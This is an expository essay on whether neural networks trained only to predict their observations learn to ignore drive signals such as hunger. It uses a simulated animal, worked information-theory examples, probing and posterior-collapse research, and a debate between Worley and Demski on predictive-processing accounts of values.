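# Whether Learning to Predict Makes an Agent Ignore Its Own Drives

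## The question and the concepts it needs

Animals and many artificial agents have internal signals that are meant to influence their behaviour, such as hunger, the reward a game-playing program receives, or the goal a user sets for a robot. These are *drive signals*. Many learning systems get most of their training from predicting what they will observe next, a task that has nothing to do with drives. An agent trained this way may not act on its drives at all.

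Suppose a simulated animal has legs, a camera and a hunger gauge that reads from 0 (fed) to 10 (starving). Engineers train its brain, a neural network, only to predict the next camera image from the current image, the gauge reading and the animal's current movement. Will the gauge affect anything the animal does?

A network trained to predict is not guaranteed to use a gauge of the agent's hunger. Hunger matters to an animal because it changes which outcomes are worth having, but the network is trained only to predict what will happen next. A hungry animal and a fed one walking down the same corridor will see the same stretch of wall. If the gauge does not improve the prediction, training may remove its influence on the network or never create any.

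The question has become practical because prediction now comes first in training many AI systems. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of how machines learn to act, describes another example in DreamerV4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Its builders first trained a video predictor on 2,500 hours of human play, with no reward information in the recordings, and only then used rewards to train behaviour inside games the predictor simulated. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes giving machines something like bodily feelings, with AI systems that monitor internal quantities such as their own energy and use them to guide decisions. The question also matters in neuroscience, where some theories hold that the brain is chiefly a predictor and treat a drive such as hunger as a *fixed prior*, a built-in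 expectation that experience cannot revise. If pure predictors tend to neglect their drives, proponents of those theories need to explain why animals eat.

### Predicting and acting

In Murphy's account, an agent keeps an internal state that summarizes what it has observed so far. The agent chooses each action by applying a rule, its *policy*, to that state. The environment then returns a new observation, the agent updates its state, and the cycle repeats. *Reinforcement learning* trains the policy to maximize the expected total reward over time, where reward is a number that scores how well things are going. A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what will follow from the agent's actions. The simulated animal's network is a world model because it takes in a movement and predicts the next image.

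The *prediction loss* is the number that training reduces, and it measures how far the predictions are from what the agent then observes. For images, it can be the average squared difference between predicted and actual pixel brightness. For a network that outputs probabilities, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. The loss is 1 bit if the network gave the outcome a probability of 1/2, and 2 bits if it gave the outcome a probability of 1/4.

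A network that only predicts images needs another mechanism to choose movements, and whether the gauge affects behavior depends partly on that mechanism. A planner can try out candidate movements in the world model and keep the ones that score best, but the score has to come from outside the predictor. A network can also learn to predict another animal's movements from recordings and carry out the movements it predicts. In the Dreamer family of agents, a separate policy reads the world model's internal state. We assume that the simulated animal works in this last way and that its policy has no other access to the gauge, so the policy never receives any information about the gauge that the predictor leaves out of its internal state.

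### Three roles for one gauge

Engineers can connect a hunger gauge to a learner as an input, a target or a teaching signal. Their choice strongly affects whether learning preserves the gauge's influence.

An *input* is something the learner reads. In the opening example, the gauge reading is an input to the network, along with the camera image. Artificial agents often receive goals the same way. Murphy writes such a policy as π(a | s, g), the probability of taking action a in situation s when the goal is g. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), the policy similarly depends on the state of the agent's body as well as on its surroundings. Writing a policy this way only means that the goal or bodily state is available to it. A policy that chose the same action for every g would still fit the formula, so an input is easy to neglect.

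A *target* is something the learner must predict. Suppose the engineers ask the network for the next gauge reading as well as the next image. Errors about hunger now add to the loss, and since present hunger is an excellent guide to hunger a second later, the network has a use for the gauge that it lacked before. Murphy lists reward among the common prediction targets for world models. Something similar may happen in brains. An essay in Asterisk sets out a theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that steers the learning. On his account the learning part contains many "Thought Assessors", circuits that each predict one innate signal, such as the onset of goosebumps or of flight from a predator. Each circuit starts with many inputs, and learning weakens the ones that do not help its prediction.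 The pruning that threatens a hunger gauge as an input therefore works in favour of an innate signal that serves as the target: the signal stays, and the unhelpful inputs go. (The essay grants that the theory is far from validated in its details.)

A drive can be a prediction target without influencing behaviour. For example, an animal could predict its own starvation very accurately and still walk past food.

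A *teaching signal* says which behaviour to strengthen. Researchers who build agents with simulated bodies have a standard way of deriving one from hunger, which *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lays out. The *set point* is the value of a bodily variable that the control system works to maintain. The drive is a function of the body's state that is smallest at the set point and reflects the distance from it, and reward is the amount by which the drive falls. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) gives the formula as

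r(t+1) = β (D(t) − D(t+1)),

where D(t) is the drive at step t and β is a constant. Let the set point of the gauge be 0, let the drive be the plain distance from it, and let β be 1. An animal that eats and brings the gauge from 7 down to 4 receives a reward of 3. A walk that takes it from 4 up to 5 earns −1. Reinforcement learning then makes the movements that led to the meal more likely.

Suppose, however, that the gauge determines the reward but is not an input to the policy, and nothing in the camera image reveals hunger. The animal will learn to head for the feeder because doing so has been rewarded overall, but it will go just as readily when full, since its inputs don't distinguish full from hungry. Hunger has shaped this habit through past rewards without controlling what the animal does now. The agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* avoid this problem because they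 observe their own internal condition as well as receiving reward from it. The *Interoceptive machine framework* also calls for using the bodily signal as both input and teaching signal.

People who disagree about whether a learner can neglect its drives may easily have different roles for a drive in mind. One may argue that an agent cannot ignore its reward, because reward is the teaching signal that changes the agent, while the other argues that a network learns to disregard an uninformative input. Both claims can be true of the same animal.

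### Lost and ignored

A drive signal is *lost* when it can no longer be decoded from the agent's internal state. It is *ignored* when changing it does not change the agent's behaviour, even if it can still be decoded. If the signal is lost from all of the policy's inputs, the policy must ignore it. But a policy can also ignore a signal that is not lost, such as a hunger level that can be decoded from the internal state but that the policy never uses.

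Researchers test for loss with a *probe*, a small classifier that they train to read a given variable from a network's internal activity. For the simulated animal, they would record the network's internal state and the gauge reading at several thousand moments, train the probe on most of these pairs to tell hungry from fed, and score it on the rest. A score at chance level suggests that the signal is lost, though a probe can also fail because it is too simple for the way the network stores the reading. A high score can come from inputs other than the gauge. If a starving animal trembles, for example, its camera shakes, and the probe may be detecting hunger from the images. Running the same test on a second network that never had a gauge would show how much of the score depends on the gauge.

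A probe cannot show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, remarks that early work with probes largely assumed that it does. Researchers can test this by intervening on the network. Yanai Elazar and co-authors used a method called amnesic probing, in which they removed a property from a language model's internal representations and measured how the model's behaviour changed. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports their conclusion that a probe's success at reading a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

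*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed case. The researchers instructed a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False", and examined a probe that detects truth from the model's activity. They split that activity into some 16,000 components and ranked them by how closely each aligned with the probe, then by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The tops of the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting components that ranked high on both flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many the researchers deleted. Deleting components that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. Yet deleting the probe-only components changed the probe's reading almost five times as much as deleting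 the shared ones.

The sizes are somewhat uncertain, because the contrast shrank to about 10.5% against 6% over five repeats with resampled data, and the study covers only one probe in one model. But the order of the three groups stayed the same throughout, which fits the earlier result that much of what a probe reads can be information the model makes little use of.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept a consistent change in behaviour after an intervention inside a network as evidence of causal influence, but they warn that a single intervention may disturb several features at once. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures how completely an intervention changes the property in question and how well it leaves other properties unchanged.

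A hunger gauge can be tested more simply, without modifying the network. The experimenter holds the camera image fixed and compares what the animal does with the gauge set to 1 and then to 9. Hunger ought to make a difference in the situation chosen, such as a fork with food on one side and a nest on the other. Identical behaviour in an empty corridor would prove very little. If the gauge is only a teaching signal, changing it may have no effect on the animal's current behaviour but still alter what it does after another week of learning, so the experimenter has to change the gauge during training and compare the animals that result.

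### What the gauge adds, in bits

Whether a reading can improve a prediction depends on what the other inputs already give away. The measure for this is *conditional mutual information*: how much a signal tells about an outcome beyond what the other inputs already tell. Write Y for the next image, G for the gauge reading and X for everything else the network reads. Then

I(Y; G | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, G).

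H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the next image once X is known, and H(Y | X, G) is what remains once the gauge reading G is known too. The difference is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the gauge reading and the next image are independent given X.

Suppose the training recordings come from a living animal at the fork that is hungry half the time. When hungry it turns left to the feeder, and when fed it turns right to the nest, so the next image shows one of two corridors. Suppose first that the network reads only the present image and the gauge. The present image shows the fork and leaves both corridors equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The gauge reading determines which corridor comes next, so no uncertainty remains and the gauge adds 1 bit of information. If the animal makes the expected turn only three times in four, about 0.81 bits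 of uncertainty remain after reading the gauge, so the gauge adds about 0.19 bits.

If the network also reads the animal's movement, as the simulated animal's network does, the turn alone determines which corridor comes next. No uncertainty remains, so the gauge adds 0 bits. The gauge is then a *redundant signal*, which is informative alone but adds nothing to the other inputs. An *irrelevant signal* varies but is statistically independent of what the network has to predict. The gauge would be irrelevant if the next image depended only on whether a door ahead opened at random. Both kinds of signal add 0 bits, but a designer who checks only whether hunger correlates with the coming images will identify the irrelevant signal and not the redundant one.

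The measure describes the data and the choice of inputs and targets, not what any particular network has learned. A positive value means that a good enough predictor could use the gauge to predict better, but a network of limited size may not learn to do so. Murphy describes this as "objective mismatch". A small model that predicts images may use its capacity on the background because predicting it correctly lowers the error more than predicting a small moving object correctly, even when the object is what matters for control. A gauge that provides 0.19 bits at an occasional fork would likewise compete for capacity with every wall and floor in view.

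## What a prediction loss does to an input that does not help

The number of bits of information a gauge adds sets an exact limit on how much it can improve a network's predictions. When a gauge adds no information, training may shrink its influence to zero or leave it in place, depending on why the gauge is useless and how the network learns.

### The largest possible gain

Write D for any drive signal, such as the gauge reading. Suppose that in situation x the outcome y occurs with probability p(y | x), and that the network gives it probability q(y | x). The network's average loss in that situation is

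−Σ p(y | x) log₂ q(y | x) = H(Y | X = x) + KL(p ‖ q).

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. The lowest average loss a network can reach without D is therefore H(Y | X), and the lowest it can reach with D is H(Y | X, D). The best achievable gain from adding D is

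H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, D) = I(Y; D | X),

which is the conditional mutual information. *On Experiments* (2025) gives the same derivation for the simpler case in which the signal is the only input.

In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) asked which losses give a sensible measure of how much an extra input helps. Their one requirement was that merging outcomes must not raise the measured benefit if it loses none of the information the extra input gives about them. They proved that, for outcomes with three or more possible values, only conditional mutual information meets this requirement, up to a constant multiplier. With two possible values, other measures meet it too.

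For other losses, the bits are a less exact guide to how much D helps. If Y and D are independent given X, D cannot lower any loss. But a signal can carry bits and still not help a network trained on squared error. Suppose the network predicts the angle of the animal's head, and hunger makes the head swing more widely but equally to both sides. The best guess under squared error is the centre whether the animal is hungry or fed, so the gauge does not help. A network that outputs probabilities would use the gauge to predict how widely the head swings.

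Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity can also be written from the side of the signal:

I(Y; D | X) = H(D | X) − H(D | X, Y) ≤ H(D | X).

An input cannot add more information to a prediction than the other inputs leave unknown about that input. Suppose the gauge reads only "hungry" or "fed", the keepers feed the animal at regular hours, and a clock lets the network infer the reading correctly nine times in ten. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the reading remain, so the gauge can add at most that much to any prediction. If the clock always reveals the reading, the gauge adds nothing. This holds even if hunger causes every turn the animal makes, because the bound depends only on how well the network can infer the reading from its other inputs. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the bound to robots that can nearly infer their instructions from the camera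 view.

The limit applies to the best possible predictor. A gauge that adds zero bits in principle can still lower a small network's loss if the gauge is much easier for that network to read than a clock shown in pixels.

### Three gauges and a predictor with two weights

A very small predictor is enough to show what training does to a useless input. Let x be an observation and d a gauge reading, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the outcome be y = x + noise. The predictor is

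ŷ = v x + w d,

and training adjusts the weights v and w to lower the average squared error. It does so by *gradient descent*: at each step it changes each weight by the slope of the error with respect to that weight, multiplied by a small step size, in the direction that lowers the error.

Suppose first that the gauge is irrelevant, so it varies independently of x and of the noise. The average error is (1 − v)² + w² plus the variance of the noise. The slope with respect to w is 2w, so at a step size of 0.05 each step subtracts a tenth of w. After 22 steps about 10% of the original weight is left, and after 44 steps about 1%. The weight shrinks without any explicit penalty for using the gauge, because a reading unrelated to the outcome makes the predictions fluctuate at random, which adds to the error. In practice, training estimates the slope from a limited batch of examples, so w hovers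 near zero instead of settling exactly there.

Training may not remove the weight on a gauge that never changes. Suppose the animal's gauge always reads 1 in the recordings, and the predictor also has an adjustable offset b, so that ŷ = v x + w d + b. The gauge and the offset each add a constant to every prediction, so training determines only the sum w + b, which has to be 0. If w starts at 0.5 and b at 0, gradient descent lowers both by the same amount and stops at w = 0.25 and b = −0.25. The predictions are then as good as they can be, but the gauge still has a weight. If the gauge later reads 9, every prediction shifts by 2, although the training data contained no information about what a reading of 9 means. Without the offset, w would have gone to zero.

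Now suppose the gauge is redundant because it exactly copies x, so d = x. The prediction becomes (v + w) x, and the error is lowest whenever v + w = 1. Gradient descent again moves both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Weights that start at v = 0.2 and w = 0.6 end at 0.3 and 0.7. Raising the gauge by 1 while holding x fixed would then change the prediction by 0.7, so the predictor does not ignore the gauge, even though removing it before training would not have reduced accuracy. But if x is the brightness of a lamp that lights up whenever the animal is hungry, a higher gauge reading makes the network predict a brighter lamp, which is different from making the animal look for food.

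Small changes to the copy alter the result considerably. Suppose the gauge is slightly noisy, so that d equals x plus an independent error with variance 0.01. The best predictor now puts all its weight on x, because using the gauge would add its error to the prediction. But the loss penalizes weight on the gauge only weakly, so at the same step size that weight takes about 9,200 steps to fall to 1%, compared with 44 for the irrelevant gauge. Training might well stop before then. If the observation were the noisy reading and the gauge the exact one, the gauge would add information and the predictor would keep using it.

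An input's scale also affects how much the network relies on it. If the gauge reading d is x divided by 10, and both weights start at zero, only about 1% of the prediction will come from d after gradient descent. A gauge reading may therefore lose most of its influence just because its values are numerically smaller than those of the other input.

### Signals that remain in hidden layers

The two-weight predictor has no *hidden layer*, the stage of a network between its inputs and outputs. A signal that does not affect the predictions can remain in a hidden layer, where the simulated animal's policy could still use it.

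When one hidden unit sits between an irrelevant gauge and the output, the unit's activity is u d, where d is the gauge reading, and the output adds w times that activity to the prediction. The gauge adds (u w)² to the error, which is zero if either weight is zero. For small steps, gradient descent keeps u² − w² constant. If u starts at 1 and w at 0.1, then w falls to zero while u ends at about 0.995. The gauge then has no effect on the output, but a probe on the hidden unit would read it almost perfectly. If both weights start at 0.1, they shrink together, and the signal fades from the hidden unit as well.

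The same contrast appears in full networks. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, trained networks with one hidden layer to classify images of a blurred spot by its horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. A separate input indicated the context. The researchers varied only the scale of the initial random weights. In the *lazy* regime, with a large scale of 3.0, the weights into the hidden layer barely changed during training. The network learned mostly by adjusting its output weights, and its hidden layer kept both positions in both contexts. In the *rich* regime, with a small scale of 0.01, training reshaped the hidden layer, which then strongly compressed whichever position was irrelevant in the current context. The lazy networks learned up to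 ten times faster, but the rich ones performed better on noisy inputs.

Flesch and colleagues also scanned the brains of people who judged pictures of trees by leaf density in one context and by branch density in another. Activity in several frontal and parietal regions resembled the rich networks, with the irrelevant feature much weaker, while early visual areas carried both features whichever one mattered. In recordings from two monkeys doing a similar task, one animal's neurons fitted the rich pattern, while the other's were mostly sensitive to a single feature. These tasks probably favour the irrelevant feature more than the hunger case does, because each feature mattered in half of the trials and a network had to keep both to do well. In the hunger case, the gauge never helps, so the hidden layer can lose it without making predictions worse.

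*Weight decay* pushes networks toward the rich result. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so every weight shrinks a little at each step unless the prediction error counteracts it. In the two-layer example, the prediction error no longer affects u once w is zero, so u keeps shrinking and the signal eventually disappears from the hidden unit. With a penalty of 0.0001 u² and a step size of 0.05, u needs about 460,000 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. A stronger penalty works sooner, and when Flesch and colleagues added one to networks that started in the lazy regime, they got the rich result. If x and d are exact copies, however, weight decay splits the weight evenly between them instead of removing one, because two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than weights of 1 and 0.

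Larger networks can also retain some information that does not help with their task. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained two standard image classifiers on pictures that combined a shape, a texture and a colour. Each network learned to name one of the three while the others varied independently, and the researchers then probed its upper layers for all three. Probes identified the irrelevant features less accurately than in an untrained network, but still above chance. Some of what a probe finds was therefore there before training. In one untrained network, a probe could identify colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. Convolutional layers scan the image for local patterns, before later layers combine information from the whole picture.

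*An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) reports a similar pattern across layers. Information about irrelevant properties of the display rose and then fell from the shallow layers to the deep ones, which suppressed it only partly. A policy that takes its input from an early layer might therefore have access to a drive signal that is unavailable to a policy using the last layer.

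When two features predicted the label equally well, Hermann and Lampinen's networks relied on one more than the other, whereas a network would use an input and its exact copy equally if their starting weights were equal. They relied on colour more than shape and shape more than texture, the same order in which probes could read the features before training. The less-used feature sometimes became harder to read than in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly. In another experiment, with strings of 32 binary digits as inputs, the networks relied more on an easy feature that matched the label 80% of the time than on a harder one that matched it 90% of the time.

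Given this preference for easy features, a network might rely on a hunger gauge rather than on visual signs of hunger, because a single number fed straight into the network is about as easy to read as an input can be. At the fork, however, the animal's current movement is just as easy to read and predicts the next corridor better than the gauge does. These experiments also used category labels as targets, and a network that has to predict whole images may need many more of its inputs.

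Limited capacity increases the pressure to drop a useless signal, especially in a noisy hidden layer, where using some activity for the gauge leaves less to represent the other quantities accurately. *Constrained latent state modeling* (Quellec, 2026) reports a controlled test with a simulated point moving in a box. An encoder compressed 12 sensor channels into four numbers, exactly as many as the point's position and velocity require. Some channels also contained four types of calibration error, such as a constant sensor bias, that stayed fixed during each run. These errors carry no information about how the point moves, but a network must represent them to predict the affected channels.

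When the network had to predict all 12 channels, a probe identified the type of calibration error from the four numbers with 98.8% accuracy. Quellec then left the affected channels out of the targets, so that the network predicted and reconstructed only six unaffected channels, though the encoder still read all 12. The probe's accuracy fell to 25.8%, close to the 25% expected by chance, while another probe could still recover the point's future position and velocity very well. The two networks also weighted the parts of their loss differently, so the comparison is not exact, and as Quellec notes, a probe near chance does not prove that the information is gone. Still, the drop is very large, and no part of the second network's loss penalized it for carrying the calibration errors, so removing the signal from the targets seems to have been enough to cause the drop. More of the signal might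 have survived in a wider internal state.

### When a decoder ignores its latent variable

A version of this problem in generative models is called *posterior collapse*. It occurs in variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress data and regenerate it. An encoder turns an image into a *latent variable*, a short list of numbers with some randomness in it, and a decoder reconstructs the image from that list. The loss includes one penalty for poor reconstruction and another for how far the latent variable's distribution for a given image departs from a default distribution that is the same for every image. The second penalty is zero if the latent variable always follows the default, but then the variable carries no information about the image. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the mutual information between the data and the latent variable falls to about zero.

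Collapse is a particular risk when the decoder has another way to predict the image. A strong decoder can generate an image one pixel at a time, predicting each pixel from the neighbours it has already produced. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) explains that the latent variable encodes only what the decoder cannot model without it. If the neighbouring pixels suffice, there is nothing left to encode, and using the latent variable would increase the total loss because it would add a penalty without improving the prediction.

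A latent variable can also collapse when it carries useful information, if using it reduces the prediction error by less than the penalty it adds to the loss. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derived a threshold for the *decoder variance*, the amount of scatter around its reconstructions that the model treats as noise. Collapse occurs when the decoder variance exceeds the variance of the data along their most variable direction (the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix). If the data have a variance of 4 along that direction, the latent variable collapses at a decoder variance of 5 but not at 3. The transition is abrupt, and experiments with several architectures agreed well with the threshold.

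A hunger gauge that adds 0.19 bits at an occasional fork could disappear in the same way if it had to pass through such a latent variable. But posterior collapse shows what happens when a signal with little or no gain is also explicitly penalized, and an ordinary network input has no penalty for its use. Without a penalty, a signal with zero gain can stay where it is, as the exact copy did.

An engineer might try to prevent the loss by forcing the latent variable to carry information. The *free bits* method does roughly this by setting a minimum for each component of the latent variable and not penalizing the model for information below that level. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) rejects the method for a model that predicts an internal representation of one part of its input from another part. In a standard autoencoder, the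 paper argues, the latent variable is the decoder's only source of information about the image, so making it carry more helps the reconstruction. The newer model's predictor also receives a representation of the part it predicts from, which is a strong alternative source of information about the target, so forcing more through the latent variable would mostly add noise. By the same reasoning, forcing a hunger reading into a world model's internal state might keep it from being lost, but the reading would be no more useful for prediction than before.

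### Predicting one's own behaviour

So far we have taken the behaviour in the data as given. But an agent that learns from its own activity produces that data itself, so whether hunger helps it predict depends on whether hunger affects what it does.

Suppose the simulated animal's network has to predict the animal's next action. The animal is hungry half the time. It seeks food with probability 0.9 when hungry and 0.1 when fed, so it seeks food half the time overall. The uncertainty about the action is 1 bit without the gauge and about 0.47 bits with it, so knowing whether the animal is hungry removes about 0.53 bits. If the animal instead sought food half the time whether hungry or fed, the uncertainty would be 1 bit with or without the gauge.

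Hunger can also help predict images that depend on actions the network has not yet seen. If hunger affects such an image only through the action, it provides no more information about the image than about the action. This follows from the data processing inequality, a standard result that *On Experiments* also derives. If a slippery floor sends the animal into the wrong corridor one time in ten, the 0.53 bits about the action become about 0.32 bits about the corridor.

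Now suppose the animal picks each action at random according to the probabilities its network predicts, and the network keeps training on those actions. The rest of this paragraph is a deduction from the definitions, not an experimental finding. An animal that starts at 0.9 and 0.1 produces actions with those frequencies on average, so its predictions are already correct and the expected slope of the loss is zero. The same is true of an animal that starts at 0.5 and 0.5, and of any animal in between, so training has no expected effect on any of them. The animal that acts on hunger has a lower loss, by 0.53 bits per action, but the other animal does not learn to act on hunger by training on its own behaviour, because its actions are unrelated to hunger and its network correctly learns to predict them without the gauge.

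The prediction loss does not favour any of these arrangements, so weak influences can decide the outcome. Suppose the network computes the log-odds of seeking food as w when the animal is hungry and −w when it is fed. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to w = 2.2. If weight decay halves w, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and hunger carries only 0.19 bits of information about whether the animal seeks food. The animal's new behaviour then becomes the training data, so the loss does not push the weight back up. Further decay brings the animal closer to ignoring its hunger. If the network were instead training on recordings of another animal that still sought food 90% of the time when hungry, the prediction error would push the weight back up.

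Chance can have a similar effect without weight decay. Suppose the network repeatedly replaces its two probabilities with the frequencies in a small sample of recent actions, one sample for each state. The frequencies are right on average, but each sample is a little off, and the errors accumulate until each probability reaches 0 or 1 and stays there. If an animal starts with a 0.9 probability of seeking food when hungry and 0.1 when fed, there is an 81% chance that it ends up seeking food always when hungry and never when fed, an 18% chance that it ends up behaving the same way in both states, and a 1% chance that it ends up seeking food only when fed.

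Two papers on agents with limited resources bear on which arrangement a designer should expect. In *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, Fox and Tishby (2015) penalize an agent for the information its actions carry about its observations, because a more responsive policy is more complex to carry out. Their agent minimizes C + I/β, where C is the average external penalty for its actions, I is the mutual information between observation and action, and β sets how much I counts relative to C. If the gauge is the animal's only observation, acting on hunger requires 0.53 bits per decision. The agent will act on hunger if starvation adds enough to C, but its optimal policy ignores the gauge if nothing in C depends on hunger.

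*Memory shapes time perception and intertemporal choices* (Ortega and Tishby, 2016) assumes that an agent can discard any information from its past that does not improve its predictions. The agent's own actions are among the events it predicts. An animal whose actions depend on how long ago it ate should therefore remember its last meal, while one that acts the same way hungry or fed may forget it. Forgetting makes the indifference harder to reverse, because a policy that receives only the agent's memory no longer receives any information about hunger. To make such an animal eat when hungry, its designers would have to add something besides self-prediction, such as a reward for reducing hunger together with a gauge reading that still reaches the policy.

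## A thought experiment: fixing one part of a predictive network

In October 2019 Gordon Worley, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people value), proposed in an online post that human values come from prediction. He modelled the brain as a hierarchy of control systems that each predict their own input. In this model, a small prediction error produces a positive signal and a large error produces a negative one, and people call the experience of these signals "good" and "bad". If this is right, researchers could study values by measuring neurons instead of inferring values from behaviour.

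A well-known objection to the proposal is that an agent seeking only to avoid surprise could sit in a dark, silent room until it starved. Worley answered that the brain cannot revise some of its predictions. If a brain permanently predicts a full stomach, hunger in the dark room will produce an error that lasts until the animal eats.

Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, doubted that this would work. He argued that if one part of a predictive network is fixed, the other parts will learn to ignore it instead of acting to make its prediction true.

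### Why the other parts would ignore it

Demski's argument depends on how each part of the hierarchy learns. A part reads signals from some of its neighbours and predicts the signals of others, and training adjusts it to reduce its own prediction error. In a row of three parts, for example, the first might predict the second's output, while the third reads that output to help predict the next camera image.

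If the second part is now fixed so that it always outputs "fed", whatever the condition of the body, its output adds 0 bits to any prediction, so the third part learns to predict the image from its other inputs. The third part may keep some weight on the constant, as the two-weight predictor did, but a constant cannot distinguish hungry moments from full ones. The first part soon learns to predict the unchanging value perfectly and then has no errors left to learn from. Even if the animal is starving, a part that predicts the hunger gauge will only learn to expect high readings.

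A fixed prediction of this kind behaves more like a stubborn belief than a desire. Demski pointed out that predicting something and wanting it affect planning very differently. An animal certain it will eat tonight has no reason to look for food, because it can plan as if food is coming, whereas one that wants to eat tonight has to consider the ways it might fail to.

Demski argued that the network would work towards the fixed prediction only if some other part learned by reinforcement, with the fixed part's prediction error as its reward signal. If the fixed prediction is a gauge reading of 0, rewarding each fall in its error is equivalent to using the homeostatic reward formula given earlier. The fixed prediction is then a set point and its error is a drive, but only because someone added a learner that strengthens whatever reduces the error.

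### Reducing error now and reducing it later

This thought experiment tests whether any system trained to reduce prediction error would learn to seek out predictable situations. Suppose the simulated animal chooses each turn by sampling from its network's predictions, and it currently turns left half the time. The network's prediction error is 1 bit per image in the left corridor, where a lamp flickers at random, and zero in the right corridor, which has no lamp.

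An animal that minimized its total error over time would learn to turn right. Training on each prediction separately does not have this effect. As in the earlier self-prediction example, training on the animal's own turns leaves their probabilities unchanged on average. Errors in the left corridor change how the network predicts the lamp but not how the animal turns, because training does not trace those errors back to the turn that led there.

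Demski traced this to a difference between learning to predict and learning to act. After making a prediction, the learner observes the right answer and can tell which way to adjust. After acting, it sees only the result of what it did, not what the alternatives would have led to, and the important consequences may come much later. Working out which earlier choices contributed to an outcome is the *credit assignment problem*, and a purely predictive learner has no mechanism for solving it.

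One participant in the discussion thought this made predictive learning sound too short-sighted. People who expect a group to start singing "Happy Birthday" directly predict only the next moment, but because they remember the song as a whole, they also implicitly predict the next thirty seconds. Feedback on the first notes is therefore also feedback on their prediction about the rest of the song. The participant agreed with Demski that a predictor would not choose outputs to make its future inputs easier to predict, but thought it might choose outputs that make the future match a prediction it had already made.

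That could be enough for an animal to pursue a goal. If it remembers "walk to the feeder, then eat" as a single sequence and carries out each movement it predicts, it will reach the feeder. But the network also has to recall this sequence when the animal is hungry, rather than one that ends in the nest. Prediction training will teach the network to do so only if feeding followed hunger in the animal's past experience. The participant's point explains how a predictor could carry out a long course of action, but not why hunger would lead it to the right one. Demski replied that his thinking was changing quickly and did not settle the question.

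Later work on language models supports part of this objection. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024) examines transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer's later predictions can draw on its internal activity at earlier points in the text, and training normally uses the errors in those predictions to adjust the earlier computations. The network might therefore learn to compute something that is useless for its present prediction but helps with a later one, which the paper calls "pre-caching". Or the features that help now may simply be the ones that help later too. To test which happens, the researchers trained models without sending errors back to earlier positions. They found clear evidence of pre-caching on artificial data built for the test, so transformers can do it, but this result doesn't show how much they do it with ordinary text.

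Pre-caching could protect a drive signal. If the simulated animal's gauge gave a reading only once an hour, a network trained this way might retain it through a long, unchanging corridor because the reading helps predict the turn at the next fork. But pre-caching doesn't make a network choose its outputs for their effects on the world. When a model learns from recorded text, its predictions don't change the words that follow, so they can't make the rest of the text easier to predict.

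Once a model is in use, however, its outputs can influence what it later reads. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, 2023) gives reasons to expect this feedback loop to close soon for language models, and suggests that this may produce a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world. Demski's argument implies that a closed loop is not enough to create this drive, because training must also credit the outputs for the lower error that follows. Engineers could do this unintentionally if they ran many models for months and kept the one with the lowest error, since this would favour any model whose outputs had made its surroundings more predictable.

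### Fixed parts with their own route to behaviour

Worley did not expect the brain to ignore its fixed parts, because he did not think the brain as a whole aims to minimize error. He saw it as just many simple control systems acting on one another, some with more influence on behaviour because of their position. The neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, may well learn to predict freely, but Worley guessed that it affects the rest of the system only through narrow channels, which stop it from taking over.

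The simulated animal illustrates how strong this reply is. Suppose it has a hardwired circuit that reads the gauge and controls the legs directly. Even if the predictive network learns to disregard the circuit's signals, the legs will still move when the circuit fires.

The circuit may even train the network to act on hunger. Suppose the circuit controls one turn in ten at the fork, and sends a hungry animal to the feeder on 90% of those turns. The network controls the other turns by sampling from its own predictions, and at first it sends the hungry animal to the feeder half the time. Overall, the hungry animal goes to the feeder 54% of the time. If the network reads the gauge and trains on all the turns, it will learn to predict 54%, and will then send the hungry animal to the feeder 54% of the time on its own turns. Each further round closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 90%, so these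 assumptions imply that after 22 rounds the network itself will send the hungry animal to the feeder about 86% of the time. In the self-prediction example of the previous section, the loss did not favour acting on hunger over ignoring it, but here a small amount of hardwired control is enough to make the network learn to act on hunger.

Worley's reply therefore identifies a way for a fixed part to keep its influence, but through a different mechanism from his original proposal. The circuit sends the animal to the feeder because of how it is wired to the legs, and the network only learns to imitate the result. The circuit also reacts to a high gauge reading without planning ahead, so it would not store food for next week.

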